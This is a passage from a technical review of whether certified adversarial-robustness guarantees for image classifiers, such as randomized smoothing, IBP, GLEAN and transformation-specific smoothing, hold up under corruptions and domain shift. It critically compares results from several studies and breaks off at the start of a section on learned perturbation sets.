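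The check also covers only one model, one dataset and one radius, and nobody can repeat it on ImageNet because the method does not scale that far. In the preprint, Sun and colleagues say they expect complete verifiers to show the same weakness, but they did not test any. A complete verifier determines whether an adversarial example exists within the radius, whereas IBP and smoothing may fail to certify an image that is safe, but it needs much more computation. Exact verification would separate two possible causes of the loss. It would also certify fewer corrupted images if they really lie closer to a decision boundary, but it would recover part of the loss if the bounds merely become looser on such images.

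The 110-layer smoothed classifier gives about 65 of every 100 clean CIFAR-10 images a correct label with a certified radius of at least 0.25. With low-frequency corruption, that falls to about 45. An operator who accepted only predictions with such a radius would therefore get about 20 fewer correct answers per 100 images under this corruption.

### Are the corrupted images simply too hard?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the steep drop in ACR reveals a shortcoming of the certified methods, not just the difficulty of classifying degraded images. They tested three of the best networks for CIFAR-10-C from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. These networks, which provide no certificates, kept a high empirical accuracy in all three frequency groups and at every severity.

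The comparison shows that a network can label most of the foggy images correctly, even at the highest severity, so fog in this benchmark does not destroy the information a classifier needs.

This comparison does not show that certification is at fault. Sun and colleagues chose the leaderboard networks because they did well on this benchmark, and at least one of them, trained with a method called AugMix, did well because its training images were altered in many different ways. The certified models had trained on Gaussian noise alone. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same variety of images, or compare an ordinary network trained only on Gaussian noise with a smoothed one.

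The comparison also uses accuracy for one side and radii for the other, and accuracy can hold steady while radii shrink. In fog, for example, an ordinary network might keep its accuracy even as its images move closer to the decision boundary. The difference in measures may therefore explain part of the contrast between steady accuracy and falling radii.

### From smaller radii to "unfit for deployment"

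The measurements are solid evidence that testing on clean images overstates how well certified defences work. They do not show that the models are unfit for use, because that depends on what a user needs. Sun and colleagues do not name a certified accuracy or a radius that would be good enough. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the smoothed classifier lacks a useful certificate for a third of the images, and some users would reject it for that reason even without corruptions. Others, who work indoors with a noisy sensor, may find the 6% loss on high-frequency corruptions tolerable.

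The conclusion is strongest for outdoor systems such as vehicles, the paper's own example. These systems routinely operate in bad weather, and in simulated fog the ImageNet model had almost no useful certificates left. A developer who quoted the figure for clean images for such a system would badly mislead the buyer.

Sun and colleagues deliberately left out the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifiers on corrupted images, since their subject was certified robustness. Without it, readers cannot tell how much of the drop in ACR comes from wrong labels and how much from smaller radii, which call for different remedies. They also cannot tell whether a buyer who rejected the certified model would do any better with an ordinary network trained on the same images, since both may be unfit.

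### Certified training compared with ordinary training

Mao and colleagues made that second comparison for deterministic defences in a benchmark first published in 2024, with a version for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They trained a seven-layer network with each of six certified training methods based on IBP, and also with adversarial training and ordinary training. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C and MNIST-C, which applies fifteen corruptions to images of handwritten digits. None of the networks had trained on these corruptions.

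The evaluation measured how much ordinary accuracy each network keeps under corruption, by dividing its accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. It did not include certificates for the corrupted images.

On MNIST-C, certified training beat ordinary training on every corruption except brightness, where adversarial training also failed. On CIFAR-10-C, certified and adversarial training both helped with blur, noise and pixelation, but both made the network less robust to changes in brightness and contrast than ordinary training did. Mao and colleagues suggest that robustness to some corruptions conflicts with adversarial robustness, since certified training mostly failed where adversarial training didn't help either.

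This partly agrees with the results of Sun and colleagues. In both studies, defences built against small perturbations work well against fine-grained corruption but poorly against changes that affect the whole image at once. The networks, certification methods and measures all differed, which makes the agreement more convincing. Brightness is an exception, because it harmed the smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 very little.

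Yet Mao and colleagues conclude that certified training may improve performance on unfamiliar data. Sun and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion mainly because they use a different baseline, and both findings can be true of the same model. Sun and colleagues compare a certified model on corrupted images with the same model on clean ones, and find a loss. Mao and colleagues compare certified with ordinary training and find that, for many corruptions, the certified network keeps a larger share of its accuracy.

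The measure Mao and colleagues chose favours certified models on CIFAR-10, because those models start from a lower accuracy. Their ordinary network classified 91% of clean images correctly, against 54% for the most accurate certified network at the usual perturbation limit of 8 brightness levels. If the ordinary network kept 75% of its accuracy under some corruption and the certified one kept 90%, the certified network would score better but classify only 49% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 68% for the ordinary one. This objection hardly matters on MNIST, where every network is at least 98% accurate on clean images.

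Mao and colleagues argue that the failures occur because training against small perturbations improves the network in the immediate neighbourhood of each image, and a global change in brightness moves the image outside it. But distance alone cannot explain the pattern. Certified training helps with Gaussian noise, even though noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an $\ell_2$ distance of about 5.5, the same as brightening every value by 0.1.

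Mao and colleagues also found that a method's rank in certified accuracy did not strongly predict its rank on corrupted images. With smoothing, the three defences ranked in the same order on clean and corrupted data. But if Mao and colleagues' finding extends beyond their own networks, developers cannot count on other defences keeping their order on corrupted images.

### Newer certified models

The evidence that the guarantees fail on corrupted images comes from models dating from 2021–22 or earlier, and certified defences, including those based on deterministic training, have improved since. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 2 brightness levels, Mao and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of plain IBP from 53% to 56% through better tuning and implementation, and reached 64% with a newer method that combines IBP with adversarial training.

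Smoothing has changed more, and many recent systems pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy than earlier systems of this kind on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, especially at large radii, with much less computation. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) deals with a distribution shift that arises inside the defence, which is a separate problem from fog and blur. The diffusion model estimates the noise incorrectly, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. The proposed remedy is to train the classifier on the worst of these cases.

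A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that computes certificates for current models on corrupted images. The nearest is by Mao and colleagues, and it measures only accuracy. Since the Gaussian baseline, SmoothAdv and MACER all lost about 21% on CIFAR-10-C despite quite different starting points, a similar loss is a reasonable guess for a newer smoothed classifier trained the same way. That guess is much less safe for systems with a diffusion model. A denoiser trained on clear photographs might remove some of the fog along with the noise, or it might leave the fog in as part of the scene and alter the object instead.

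## The case that certified robustness carries over to new domains

Smoothed classifiers keep about four fifths of their average certified radius on CIFAR-10-C, whose images differ from those used in training. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested robust models on images from sources absent from the training data and concluded that both certified and empirical robustness generalize to new domains.

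Researchers who say that robustness generalizes mean that a model keeps a considerable part of it in a new domain, and that a model with more robustness on its source domains tends to have more on the new one too. They expect some loss, and their results show that it usually occurs.

### Testing on an unseen domain

Alhamoud and colleagues trained each model on several domains at once, then tested it on an unseen domain without further training. Their main dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out each style in turn as the unseen domain and averaged the results.

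Standard randomized smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies per image, certified robustness to pixel perturbations. DeformRS certified robustness to five deformations: rotation, translation, scaling, affine transformations and a wavy distortion built from cosine patterns. It smooths over randomly deformed copies of an image and gives a radius in terms of, for example, the angle of rotation.

As in the corruption tests, a certificate for a sketch covers small changes to that sketch but not the shift from photographs to sketches.

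### How much of the certified radius remains

For each kind of perturbation, Alhamoud and colleagues plot certified accuracy against the radius, with one curve for the source domains and one for the unseen domain. With a ResNet-50 and pixel perturbations, the ACR was only about 6% lower in the unseen domain. Much of the certified robustness to deformations also remained. Replacing the ResNet-50 with ViT-Base, a stronger, transformer-based network, raised the ACR in the unseen domain for both pixel perturbations and deformations.

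Smoothing depends on a network's tolerance of noise, and their explanation is that this tolerance carries over to new domains. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the test images, a network trained without noise labelled 24% of the source images and 21% of the unseen-domain images correctly. Training on noisy images raised these figures to 86% and 69%.

Robustness to deformations transferred less well as the deformations grew stronger. Under the mildest rotations tested, a network trained on rotated images was 94% accurate in the source domain and 79% accurate in the unseen domain. Under the strongest, it was 89% and 62% accurate, respectively.

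The loss is probably larger than 6%. With noise of 0.25, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 91% in the source domain to 75% in the unseen domain, a relative drop of 18%. An ACR that counts wrong predictions as zero should fall by at least about as much, unless the radii on the remaining images grew. Alhamoud and colleagues may have left wrong predictions out, since they describe their measure as the ACR "of correctly classified samples", but they also say they follow Zhai and colleagues, who count them as zero. If the average radius of correctly classified images fell by 6% and the number of such images fell by 18%, the usual ACR would fall by about 23%, close to the 21% that Sun and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10-C.

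The curves also overstate the performance of any single classifier, because at each radius they show the best certified accuracy across all the smoothing levels tried, whereas a deployed system must use one level.

### The shift determines what share remains

The same study reports empirical robustness in more detail. Alhamoud and colleagues compared two forms of adversarial training, with perturbations limited to 2 brightness levels out of 256. The first, which they call PGD after the attack that generates its examples, trains on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. The second, TRADES, adds a penalty for changes in the prediction between an image and its perturbed copy. The table gives the percentage accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

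| Dataset | PGD, source | PGD, unseen domain | TRADES, source | TRADES, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0 | 56.7 | 79.9 | 58.0 |
| OfficeHome | 52.3 | 34.0 | 54.5 | 35.8 |
| VLCS | 58.8 | 47.1 | 63.0 | 52.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 52.9 | 4.0 | 58.6 | 5.5 |

On all four datasets, TRADES was more robust than PGD on both the source domains and the unseen domain. The two defences kept similar shares of their robust accuracy on each dataset: 75% and 73% on PACS, 65% and 66% on OfficeHome, 80% and 84% on VLCS, and 7% and 9% on TerraIncognita. The three smoothed classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested also had equal relative losses. In both studies, the share kept depended mostly on the shift, while better training raised robustness before the shift.

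The ranking has one exception. When Alhamoud and colleagues doubled the perturbation limit, PGD scored higher than TRADES on the OfficeHome source domains (41.8% against 39.0%) but slightly lower in the unseen domain (25.2% against 26.4%). TRADES's scores varied so much between runs in this test that the reversal may be due to chance.

Source robustness is a much poorer guide to the level of robustness in the new domain. With PGD training, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita are within a percentage point of each other in source robustness but 30 points apart in the new domain. TerraIncognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras, and each domain is a different camera location. The PGD-trained network lost both accuracy and robustness at the new location. It labelled 72% of unattacked images correctly at the familiar locations but only 28% at the new one. The share of correct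 predictions that attacks overturned rose from 26% to 86%.

Robust training did not improve ordinary accuracy in the new domain either. On PACS, an ordinary network classified 80% of unseen-domain images correctly, the PGD-trained network 75% and the TRADES-trained network 72%. Earlier research on transfer learning found that robust training helps on new tasks, but those networks received some further training on the target data.

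### Visual similarity is a poor predictor

Alhamoud and colleagues tested whether a model loses less robustness on images that look more like its training images, which could help predict the loss in advance. They measured similarity with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a pre-trained network extracts from two sets of images. A higher FID means the sets are less similar.

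Photographs had the highest FID of the four PACS styles, at 34.3, and were also the least similar by a more robust version of the measure. Yet certified robustness carried over best to them, and for translations the ACR was 0.1 higher on photographs than on the source domains.

Four domains are too few to rule out a correlation, and the network had probably been trained on photographs before. Alhamoud and colleagues started their adversarially trained models from ImageNet weights. If the certified models started the same way, they had learned from over a million photographs before training on paintings, cartoons and sketches. This broad pre-training may also partly explain other cases of transfer. The smoothed classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 apparently did not have it.

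### A new hospital

Camelyon17 is a more realistic test. It contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, and the model has to decide whether each image contains a tumour. Alhamoud and colleagues trained on images from four hospitals and tested on images from the fifth.

The PGD-trained model had an accuracy of 83% under attack at the familiar hospitals and 61% at the new one. TRADES did better, with 86% and 68%. Robust training reduced accuracy only slightly on unattacked images from the new hospital, from 94% for an ordinary model to 91% for the PGD-trained one. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that differences between hospitals may resemble the pixel perturbations used in training.

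The certificates held up less well. For pixel perturbations, certified accuracy dropped four times as much at the new hospital as on PACS, which Alhamoud and colleagues call concerning. The attack-based results show no such difference, since the PGD-trained models kept 73% of their robust accuracy on Camelyon17 and 75% on PACS. This discrepancy is another reason to treat the small certified loss on PACS with caution.

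For rotations, the curves for the familiar and new hospitals were almost the same. This is weak evidence about the method, because a tissue sample has no right way up and looks much the same when rotated.

### The pattern across 706 models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested on a much larger scale whether robustness on familiar data predicts robustness under shift. They evaluated all 706 of their models with attacks rather than certificates, taking 187 models from RobustBench and other published work and training the rest themselves. Their shifts include the fifteen standard corruptions and alternative test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Unlike Alhamoud and colleagues, they studied models trained on a single source domain, which is the usual practice.

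Li and colleagues found that, for most shifts, a straight line predicts a model's robustness on shifted data from its robustness on ordinary test data. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, was above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. They note that RobustBench had reported such a trend earlier, but only for three shifts and 39 models of two related architectures.

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, models keep roughly the same share of their robustness when the data shifts. The most robust model on ordinary images had 70.7% accuracy under attack, which fell to 44.4% on shifted data. The least robust model that Li and colleagues list fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. They observe that the better models lose more and speak of diminishing returns. That is true in percentage points, but the best model kept 63% of its robustness and the weakest 58%. When every model keeps about the same share, the better ones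 must lose more points.

The trend is weaker for noise, fog and contrast, and weaker still when Li and colleagues leave out the poorer models. It is therefore least reliable among the strong models that a developer would choose between. One of these, trained with a method called HAT, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

Even if the trend is reliable, robustness on shifted data may remain limited. Li and colleagues extended each trend line to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on ordinary data. Under the usual limits on how much each pixel can change, such a model would reach only 66% robustness on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. For fog on ImageNet, the slope is about 0.1, so ten more points of ordinary robustness would add about one point in fog. These ceilings assume the lines continue far beyond the present data,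 which no one can check yet.

The results concern certificates indirectly. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, so if a shift makes accuracy under attack collapse, certified accuracy collapses too. But good robustness under attack does not imply that anyone can prove it.

Li and colleagues also found that a network can classify shifted images accurately yet have almost no robustness to attack. The top network on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard, CARD-Deck, classified 83.5% of shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly, but attacks reduced this to 0.5%. This weakens the comparison that Sun and colleagues drew between their smoothed classifiers and leading networks for corrupted images, because those networks may have kept their accuracy while having almost no robustness to begin with.

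Robustness in a new domain may be predictable without labels. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of robust models agreed on adversarial examples. Agreement on ordinary data predicted agreement on shifted data, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for a newer CIFAR-10 test set and 0.95 for impulse noise. Researchers already use such agreement to estimate ordinary accuracy on unlabelled data. An operator with several models might therefore be able to estimate robustness under a shift in the same way, though Li and colleagues tested only two shifts.

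### Why certified rankings can fail to predict accuracy

Mao and colleagues found a weak link between a method's certified accuracy and its rank on corrupted images, but they based that rank on how much ordinary accuracy the method kept. Li and colleagues also found no clear correlation on CIFAR-10 when they used robustness on ordinary data to predict accuracy on shifted data. The trend appears when both measurements concern robustness or both concern accuracy. The result from Mao and colleagues therefore leaves open whether methods ranked by certified robustness would keep the same order under corruption.

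Their other results suggest why different defences might lose similar shares. They tested their six certified networks on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with perturbations of up to 2 brightness levels. All six certified 4,311 of the images, and all six failed to certify 2,350. If the networks' successes were independent, those counts would have been about 507 and 35. Whether an image gets a certificate therefore depends heavily on the image itself. If a corruption makes the same images harder for every method, the methods should lose about equally, but these counts come from uncorrupted images and cannot confirm that this happens.

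Mao and colleagues also found that training with a larger perturbation limit on handwritten digits seldom made much difference to accuracy under corruption. Stronger certified training is therefore not a reliable way to improve accuracy on corrupted data.

### When the training data contain a misleading clue

Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, object that certified robustness fails to carry over when a model relies on spurious correlations. A spurious correlation links the label to a feature that does not determine it, such as a background that often appears behind one kind of animal in the training data. In another domain, the same feature may appear with a different label.

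Their first example is Colored MNIST, in which a classifier must tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Most low digits in the training data are green and most high digits are red. Colour alone predicts the right answer for 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other. In the test domain the colours are reversed, so colour alone is right for only 10% of images.

At $\sigma = 0.25$, a smoothed classifier reached an accuracy of 21% and an ACR of 0.07 on the test domain, compared with 72% and 0.37 on uncoloured MNIST. With two classes, guessing would be right half the time, so 21% means the classifier had mostly learned to read the colour. The original Colored MNIST deliberately mislabels a quarter of the images, which would explain the low accuracy even on uncoloured digits.

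This failure was especially clear with consistency regularization, a training penalty for giving different predictions on different noisy copies of an image. At $\sigma = 0.12$, the classifier had a certified accuracy of 12.1% at radius 0 and 10.3% at radius 0.45. It was right on little more than the 10% of images whose colour still matched the label, and most of its correct predictions were certified at the larger radius. Its wrong predictions probably had large radii too, because a digit's colour is easy to see through noise.

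Spurious correlations may also explain the collapse on TerraIncognita, where the background changes between camera locations. They are a less obvious explanation for the losses in fog, because fog does not change which backgrounds go with which labels.

### How GLEAN works

Qiao and colleagues propose GLEAN, a defence designed to remove the misleading features before certification. Its encoder $\Psi$ turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation, and its classifier $\beta$ assigns a label to that representation.

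The training method, invariant risk minimization, looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every training domain. It minimizes

$$\sum_{d}\left[R^d(\beta\circ\Psi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}\,R^d\big(w\cdot(\beta\circ\Psi)\big)\big\|^2_{\,w=1}\right],$$

where $R^d$ is the prediction error in domain $d$, $\lambda$ is a weight and $w$ is a number that scales the classifier's outputs. If scaling them slightly up or down would reduce the error in some domain, the gradient there is not zero and the classifier incurs a penalty. A classifier that relies on colour should be more confident in the domain where colour is right 90% of the time than where it is right 80% of the time, so no single scale suits both. One that relies on the shape of the digit can use the same scale in both and avoid the penalty.

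GLEAN then applies smoothing to the representation instead of the pixels. It adds Gaussian noise to $z = \Psi(x)$, counts the votes of $\beta$, and computes a radius $CR_z$ with the usual formula. This radius covers changes to the representation, whereas an attacker changes the image. To connect the two, Qiao and colleagues use a 1-Lipschitz encoder, which never increases the distance between two inputs:

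$$\|\Psi(x)-\Psi(x')\|_2 \le \|x-x'\|_2.$$

If an image changes by less than $CR_z$, its representation therefore also changes by less than $CR_z$, and the label stays the same. The classifier $\beta$ is only the last layer, so the encoder needs to process each image only once.

### How well GLEAN performs

Qiao and colleagues tested GLEAN on three two-class datasets and built a reversed correlation into each. In CelebA, the task is to recognise smiles, and the misleading clue is blond hair. In DomainNet, the task is to tell animals from vehicles, and the clue is whether the picture is clip art or a sketch. The table compares GLEAN at $\sigma = 0.12$ with the best result from four smoothing baselines: Gaussian-augmented training, MACER, SmoothAdv and consistency regularization.

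| Dataset | Accuracy, best baseline | Accuracy, GLEAN | ACR, best baseline | ACR, GLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 27% | 64% | 0.052 | 0.247 |
| CelebA | 31% | 62% | 0.122 | 0.233 |
| DomainNet | 33% | 63% | 0.127 | 0.209 |

GLEAN depends less on the misleading clues. Removing the invariance penalty made the results worse on all three datasets, so the penalty accounts for at least part of the gain.

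The baselines are easy to beat, however, because the reversal pushed them well below chance. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be right on half of a balanced test set, and its votes would always be unanimous. At $\sigma = 0.12$ its radius would be about 0.457 on every image, giving an ACR of about 0.229. GLEAN's ACR is barely higher than this on CelebA and is lower on DomainNet. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the constant classifier would have an ACR of about 0.48, and GLEAN's results of 0.410, 0.377 and 0.275 are all lower. GLEAN is still the better classifier, since its accuracy is above 50%, but its certified radii are poor.

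The tests were also small. Qiao and colleagues used networks of three or four layers, and the DomainNet test domain has only 200 images. Removing the Lipschitz constraint made GLEAN slightly worse on Colored MNIST and CelebA, but not on DomainNet. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the constraint limits what a network can learn from complex images. Without the constraint, though, a radius in the representation would give no guarantee for the image.

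### What the cross-domain theorem assumes

Qiao and colleagues present a theorem that is meant to extend the guarantee from one domain to another. For images with representations $z^d$ and $z^{d'}$ in two domains, it states that the smoothed classifier $g_\beta$ gives both the same label $y_A$:

$$g_\beta(z^d+\delta_z) = g_\beta(z^{d'}+\delta_z) = y_A \quad\text{for all } \|\delta_z\|_2 < CR_z.$$

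The main stated assumption is causal invariance: given the features $C$ that determine the label, such as the shape of a digit, the probability of each label is the same in every domain. The proof also assumes that Gaussian noise does not change the distribution of the classifier's outputs. It concludes that two images with the same prediction get the same vote shares, and therefore the same radius.

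The argument depends mostly on that supposition, which is generally false. Suppose the representation is a single number and the classifier labels an image "low digit" whenever the number is above 0. Images at 1 and 0.1 both get this label. With noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, nearly all noisy copies of the first image keep it, but only about 66% of the second's do. Their certified radii are 1 and 0.1, so a shift of $-0.5$ leaves the first label unchanged and flips the second. If noise never changed the classifier's output, every vote would be unanimous and counting votes would be unnecessary.

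Qiao and colleagues explain the theorem using a stronger condition, that the two images have the same representation. The conclusion then holds, but only because the classifier receives the same input twice, and the theorem reduces to the ordinary smoothing guarantee at one point. Causal invariance describes how labels depend on the true causes. It cannot ensure that an encoder finds those causes in a domain it has never seen, so it does not guarantee that the representations match. Training with the invariance penalty encourages the encoder to find them, but there is no proof that it succeeds.

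If the two representations are less than $CR_z$ apart, the smoothed classifier gives them the same label, so they don't have to be exactly equal. But the Lipschitz constraint only ensures that they are no farther apart than the images, and brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it by 5.5. A useful guarantee across domains would need a much tighter bound on how far the shift can move the representation.

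GLEAN's certificate for an individual image in the new domain holds whether or not the encoder has found the true causes.

### Do the two positions contradict each other?

Most of the disagreement with Sun and colleagues is about emphasis, since losing 21% is the same result as retaining 79%. Both groups also find that the method that performs better on familiar data tends to perform better on unfamiliar data.

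The size of the loss differs partly because the tests are different. Training on three styles of picture may prepare a network for a fourth better than training on clear photographs prepares it for fog. The two groups may also have averaged the radii differently. Certifying one set of smoothed classifiers on both PACS and corrupted images, with wrong predictions counted as zero, would show how much of the difference remains when the method is the same.

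Alhamoud and colleagues recommend improving robustness on the source domains as one way to improve it elsewhere. This is sound advice where much of the robustness carries over, as on PACS or VLCS, but it helps much less for fog on ImageNet. There, Sun and colleagues found that the Gaussian-trained classifier kept only about 2% of its ACR, and the attack-tested models of Li and colleagues gain about one point of robustness for every ten gained on the source domain. A developer whose system must work in such fog has little to gain from a better defence of the same kind, even if that defence would still rank first.

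## The case for certifying the shift itself

A better defence of the same kind gains little in heavy fog, so some researchers change what the certificate covers. They argue that a small $\ell_2$ ball is the wrong shape for natural shift. Brightening a photograph moves it far outside any certified ball, yet a single number describes the change. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies robustness to changes in such numbers. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, accept that norm-bounded guarantees suit protection against malicious attackers, but argue that a change in the weather matters more in many other applications and that simple equations often cannot describe it.

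Every method of this kind needs a description of the shift, which may be a formula, a generator trained on examples, or a limit on how far the whole data distribution can move.

### Smoothing over a named transformation

TSS stands for transformation-specific smoothing. It keeps the majority vote of randomized smoothing and changes the noise. Instead of adding random values to the pixels, the defender draws a random amount of, say, blur, applies it to the image, and lets the base classifier $f$ label the result. Write $\phi(x,\alpha)$ for the image $x$ transformed by an amount $\alpha$. The smoothed classifier is then

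$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(\phi(x,\varepsilon))=c\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random amount of the transformation. DeformRS, which Alhamoud and colleagues used on unseen domains, applies the same idea to deformations. The certificate covers a range of amounts. Testing a fine grid of amounts would not achieve this, because it would leave the values in between unproved.

Suppose the weather blurs an image by $\alpha$ and the defender then blurs it again by $\varepsilon$. Li, Rimanic and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if the two steps together equal one step of the same kind:

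$$\phi(\phi(x,\alpha),\varepsilon) = \phi(x,\gamma_\alpha(\varepsilon)).$$

In the simplest case, the amounts add up, so $\gamma_\alpha(\varepsilon)=\alpha+\varepsilon$. This holds for uniform changes in brightness, and for Gaussian blur if $\alpha$ is the squared width of the blur. The corruption then shifts the distribution of random amounts by $\alpha$, just as an attacker's perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies in ordinary smoothing. The same argument, based on how much the original and shifted distributions overlap, gives a certified radius, but the distribution now has one dimension instead of 150,528.

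With brightness noise of standard deviation 0.4, an 84% vote certifies every uniform shift of up to 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale. A shift of 0.4 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 155 on an ImageNet image, while pixel smoothing at $\sigma = 0.5$ can certify a length of at most 1.9.

Blur can only increase, so the defender can use noise that takes only positive values. For exponential noise with mean $m$, the worst case is easy to work out. After a blur of $\alpha$, total amounts below $\alpha$ no longer occur, and every amount above $\alpha$ becomes $e^{\alpha/m}$ times as likely. The share of wrong votes, at most $1-p_A$ before, can therefore grow by that factor and no more. The label is safe as long as the result stays below one half, which gives

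$$\alpha < m\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)}.$$

With $m=10$, a 99% vote certifies blur with a squared width of up to 39, or a standard deviation of up to about 6 pixels. Li, Rimanic and colleagues compared exponential, uniform and folded Gaussian noise of equal variance, and found that exponential noise gave the largest average radius for blur on all three of their datasets.

Brightness and contrast together are resolvable but not additive, because a change in contrast also rescales the random brightness that the defender adds. TSS first bounds how much this rescaling can alter the vote and then applies the usual argument. A single certificate can also cover blur, translation, brightness and contrast together.

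### Rotation and scaling

Rotating a digital image by 15 degrees twice does not give quite the same pixels as rotating it once by 30, since each rotation has to interpolate between pixels. Rotation is therefore not resolvable. Li, Rimanic and colleagues call it differentially resolvable, meaning that a second, resolvable transformation can turn any rotated version into any other. They use the plainest one available, which is adding the difference between the two images pixel by pixel. The certificate then takes three steps:

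1. Rotate the image to many evenly spaced angles across the range.
2. Certify each rotated copy with ordinary Gaussian smoothing, and keep the smallest radius $R$.
3. Bound the $\ell_2$ distance from every in-between rotation to the nearest of these copies. If the bound is below $R$ and all the copies have the same label, the whole range is safe.

The third step again involves infinitely many angles. TSS measures the distances on a second, finer grid and adds a limit on how fast they can change between grid points. The finer grid adds little computation because it needs no calls to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, this step took under two seconds for 556 angles with 200 finer points in each gap. The whole certification takes longer, roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per image on ImageNet.

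### Results on ImageNet

The table gives percentages of 500 ImageNet test images. The attacks are adaptive and stay within the permitted range.

| Transformation and range | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast, each ±40% | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur, squared width up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
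| Translation up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Blur, translation, brightness and contrast together, smaller ranges | 32.8 | 47.4 | 4.0 |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

The ordinary network was right on 74.4% of unaltered images, so a certified accuracy of 70% under brightness changes is only a small drop. But for rotation and scaling, TSS has to fall back on pixel noise, and the noise it used for rotation reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 46%. For scaling, the ordinary network did better under attack than TSS did, so someone who cared only about scaling and did not need a proof would be better off without the defence.

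The noise must also match the range of translations to be certified. With translation noise of 20 pixels, no image could be certified at 100 pixels, because 100,000 samples limit the certified radius to about 3.8 times the noise, or 76 pixels. At 100 pixels, noise of 30 pixels certified 50.0% of the images and noise of 40 pixels certified 55.4%.

These certificates start from the clean test image, but an operator has only the image the camera delivered. A certificate computed from the delivered image proves different things for different transformations. A brightness certificate covers both brightening and darkening, so it also covers the image as it was before the change. A blur certificate covers only further blur, so it cannot show that the sharp original would have received the same label.

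The mathematics also assumes an idealized transformation. The brightness certificates in TSS ignore clipping, which limits pixel values to between 0 and 1. Real cameras saturate, so an overexposed sky loses detail that adjusting the brightness cannot restore.

A simple model of fog blends the image with a fixed grey layer $h$, so that $\phi(x,u) = e^{-u}x + (1-e^{-u})h$. A thickness of $u$ followed by a thickness of $v$ gives a thickness of $u+v$, so this fog is additive and the formula for exponential noise applies. With a mean thickness of 0.5, a 90% vote would certify every fog of this kind up to a blend that is 55% grey. But the defender has to know $h$. Real fog is patchy and thickens with distance, so its layer differs from scene to scene, and describing all the possible layers would take thousands of numbers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) objects more generally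 that certificates for geometric changes depend on hand-crafted perturbations that simple models can define.

### Learning the set of corruptions from examples

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, replace the formula with a generative model. They need pairs of images, each a clean image $x$ and a corrupted version $\tilde{x}$. From these they train a generator $g(z,x)$ that takes a clean image and a short list of numbers $z$, the latent code, and produces a corrupted image. The learned perturbation set of $x$ contains everything the generator can produce from codes up to a certain length:

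$$S(x) = \{\,g(z,x) : \|z\|\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

Their generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder network takes the clean and corrupted images and condenses the corruption into a code, and the generator learns to rebuild the corrupted image from the code and the clean image. A third network takes only the clean image and predicts which codes are likely. Training reduces both the rebuilding error and the difference between the encoder's output and this prediction. Reducing the difference matters because the set has to be defined for images whose corrupted versions have not been observed.

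A useful set should contain something close to every real corruption, and Wong and Kolter prove that it will if training reaches a given quality. If a ball of codes contains 90% of the likely ones, then a slightly larger ball contains a code whose image differs from the real corrupted one by a squared distance of at most $1/0.9$ times the bound on the average squared rebuilding error. The more the encoder and the prediction disagree, the bigger the larger ball has to be. The theorem gives no bound for a kind of fog that was missing from the training pairs.

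### How the generator's error affects the guarantee

The certificate covers the images in $S(x)$, and a real foggy image is only near one of them. Wong and Kolter trained on twelve of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions at the highest severity and report an average approximation error of 0.005. They give mean squared error as an example of their distance measure. If 0.005 is the mean squared error per pixel value on the 0-to-1 scale, the $\ell_2$ gap between a real corrupted image and its stand-in is about

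$$\sqrt{3072\times 0.005}\approx 3.9.$$

If they first rescaled the pixel values by their spread, as is common, the gap is nearer 1. Both figures exceed 0.95, the largest radius that pixel smoothing at $\sigma=0.25$ can certify, so an ordinary certificate around each generated image cannot close the gap. TSS does allow such a margin on top of its transformations. For rotation with brightness on ImageNet, adding an $\ell_2$ margin of 0.05 hardly lowers the certified share.

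A generator can also err in the other direction and produce images that no weather would produce, or in which the object is unrecognisable. Certification may then fail even though the classifier is sound.

### What the learned sets can certify

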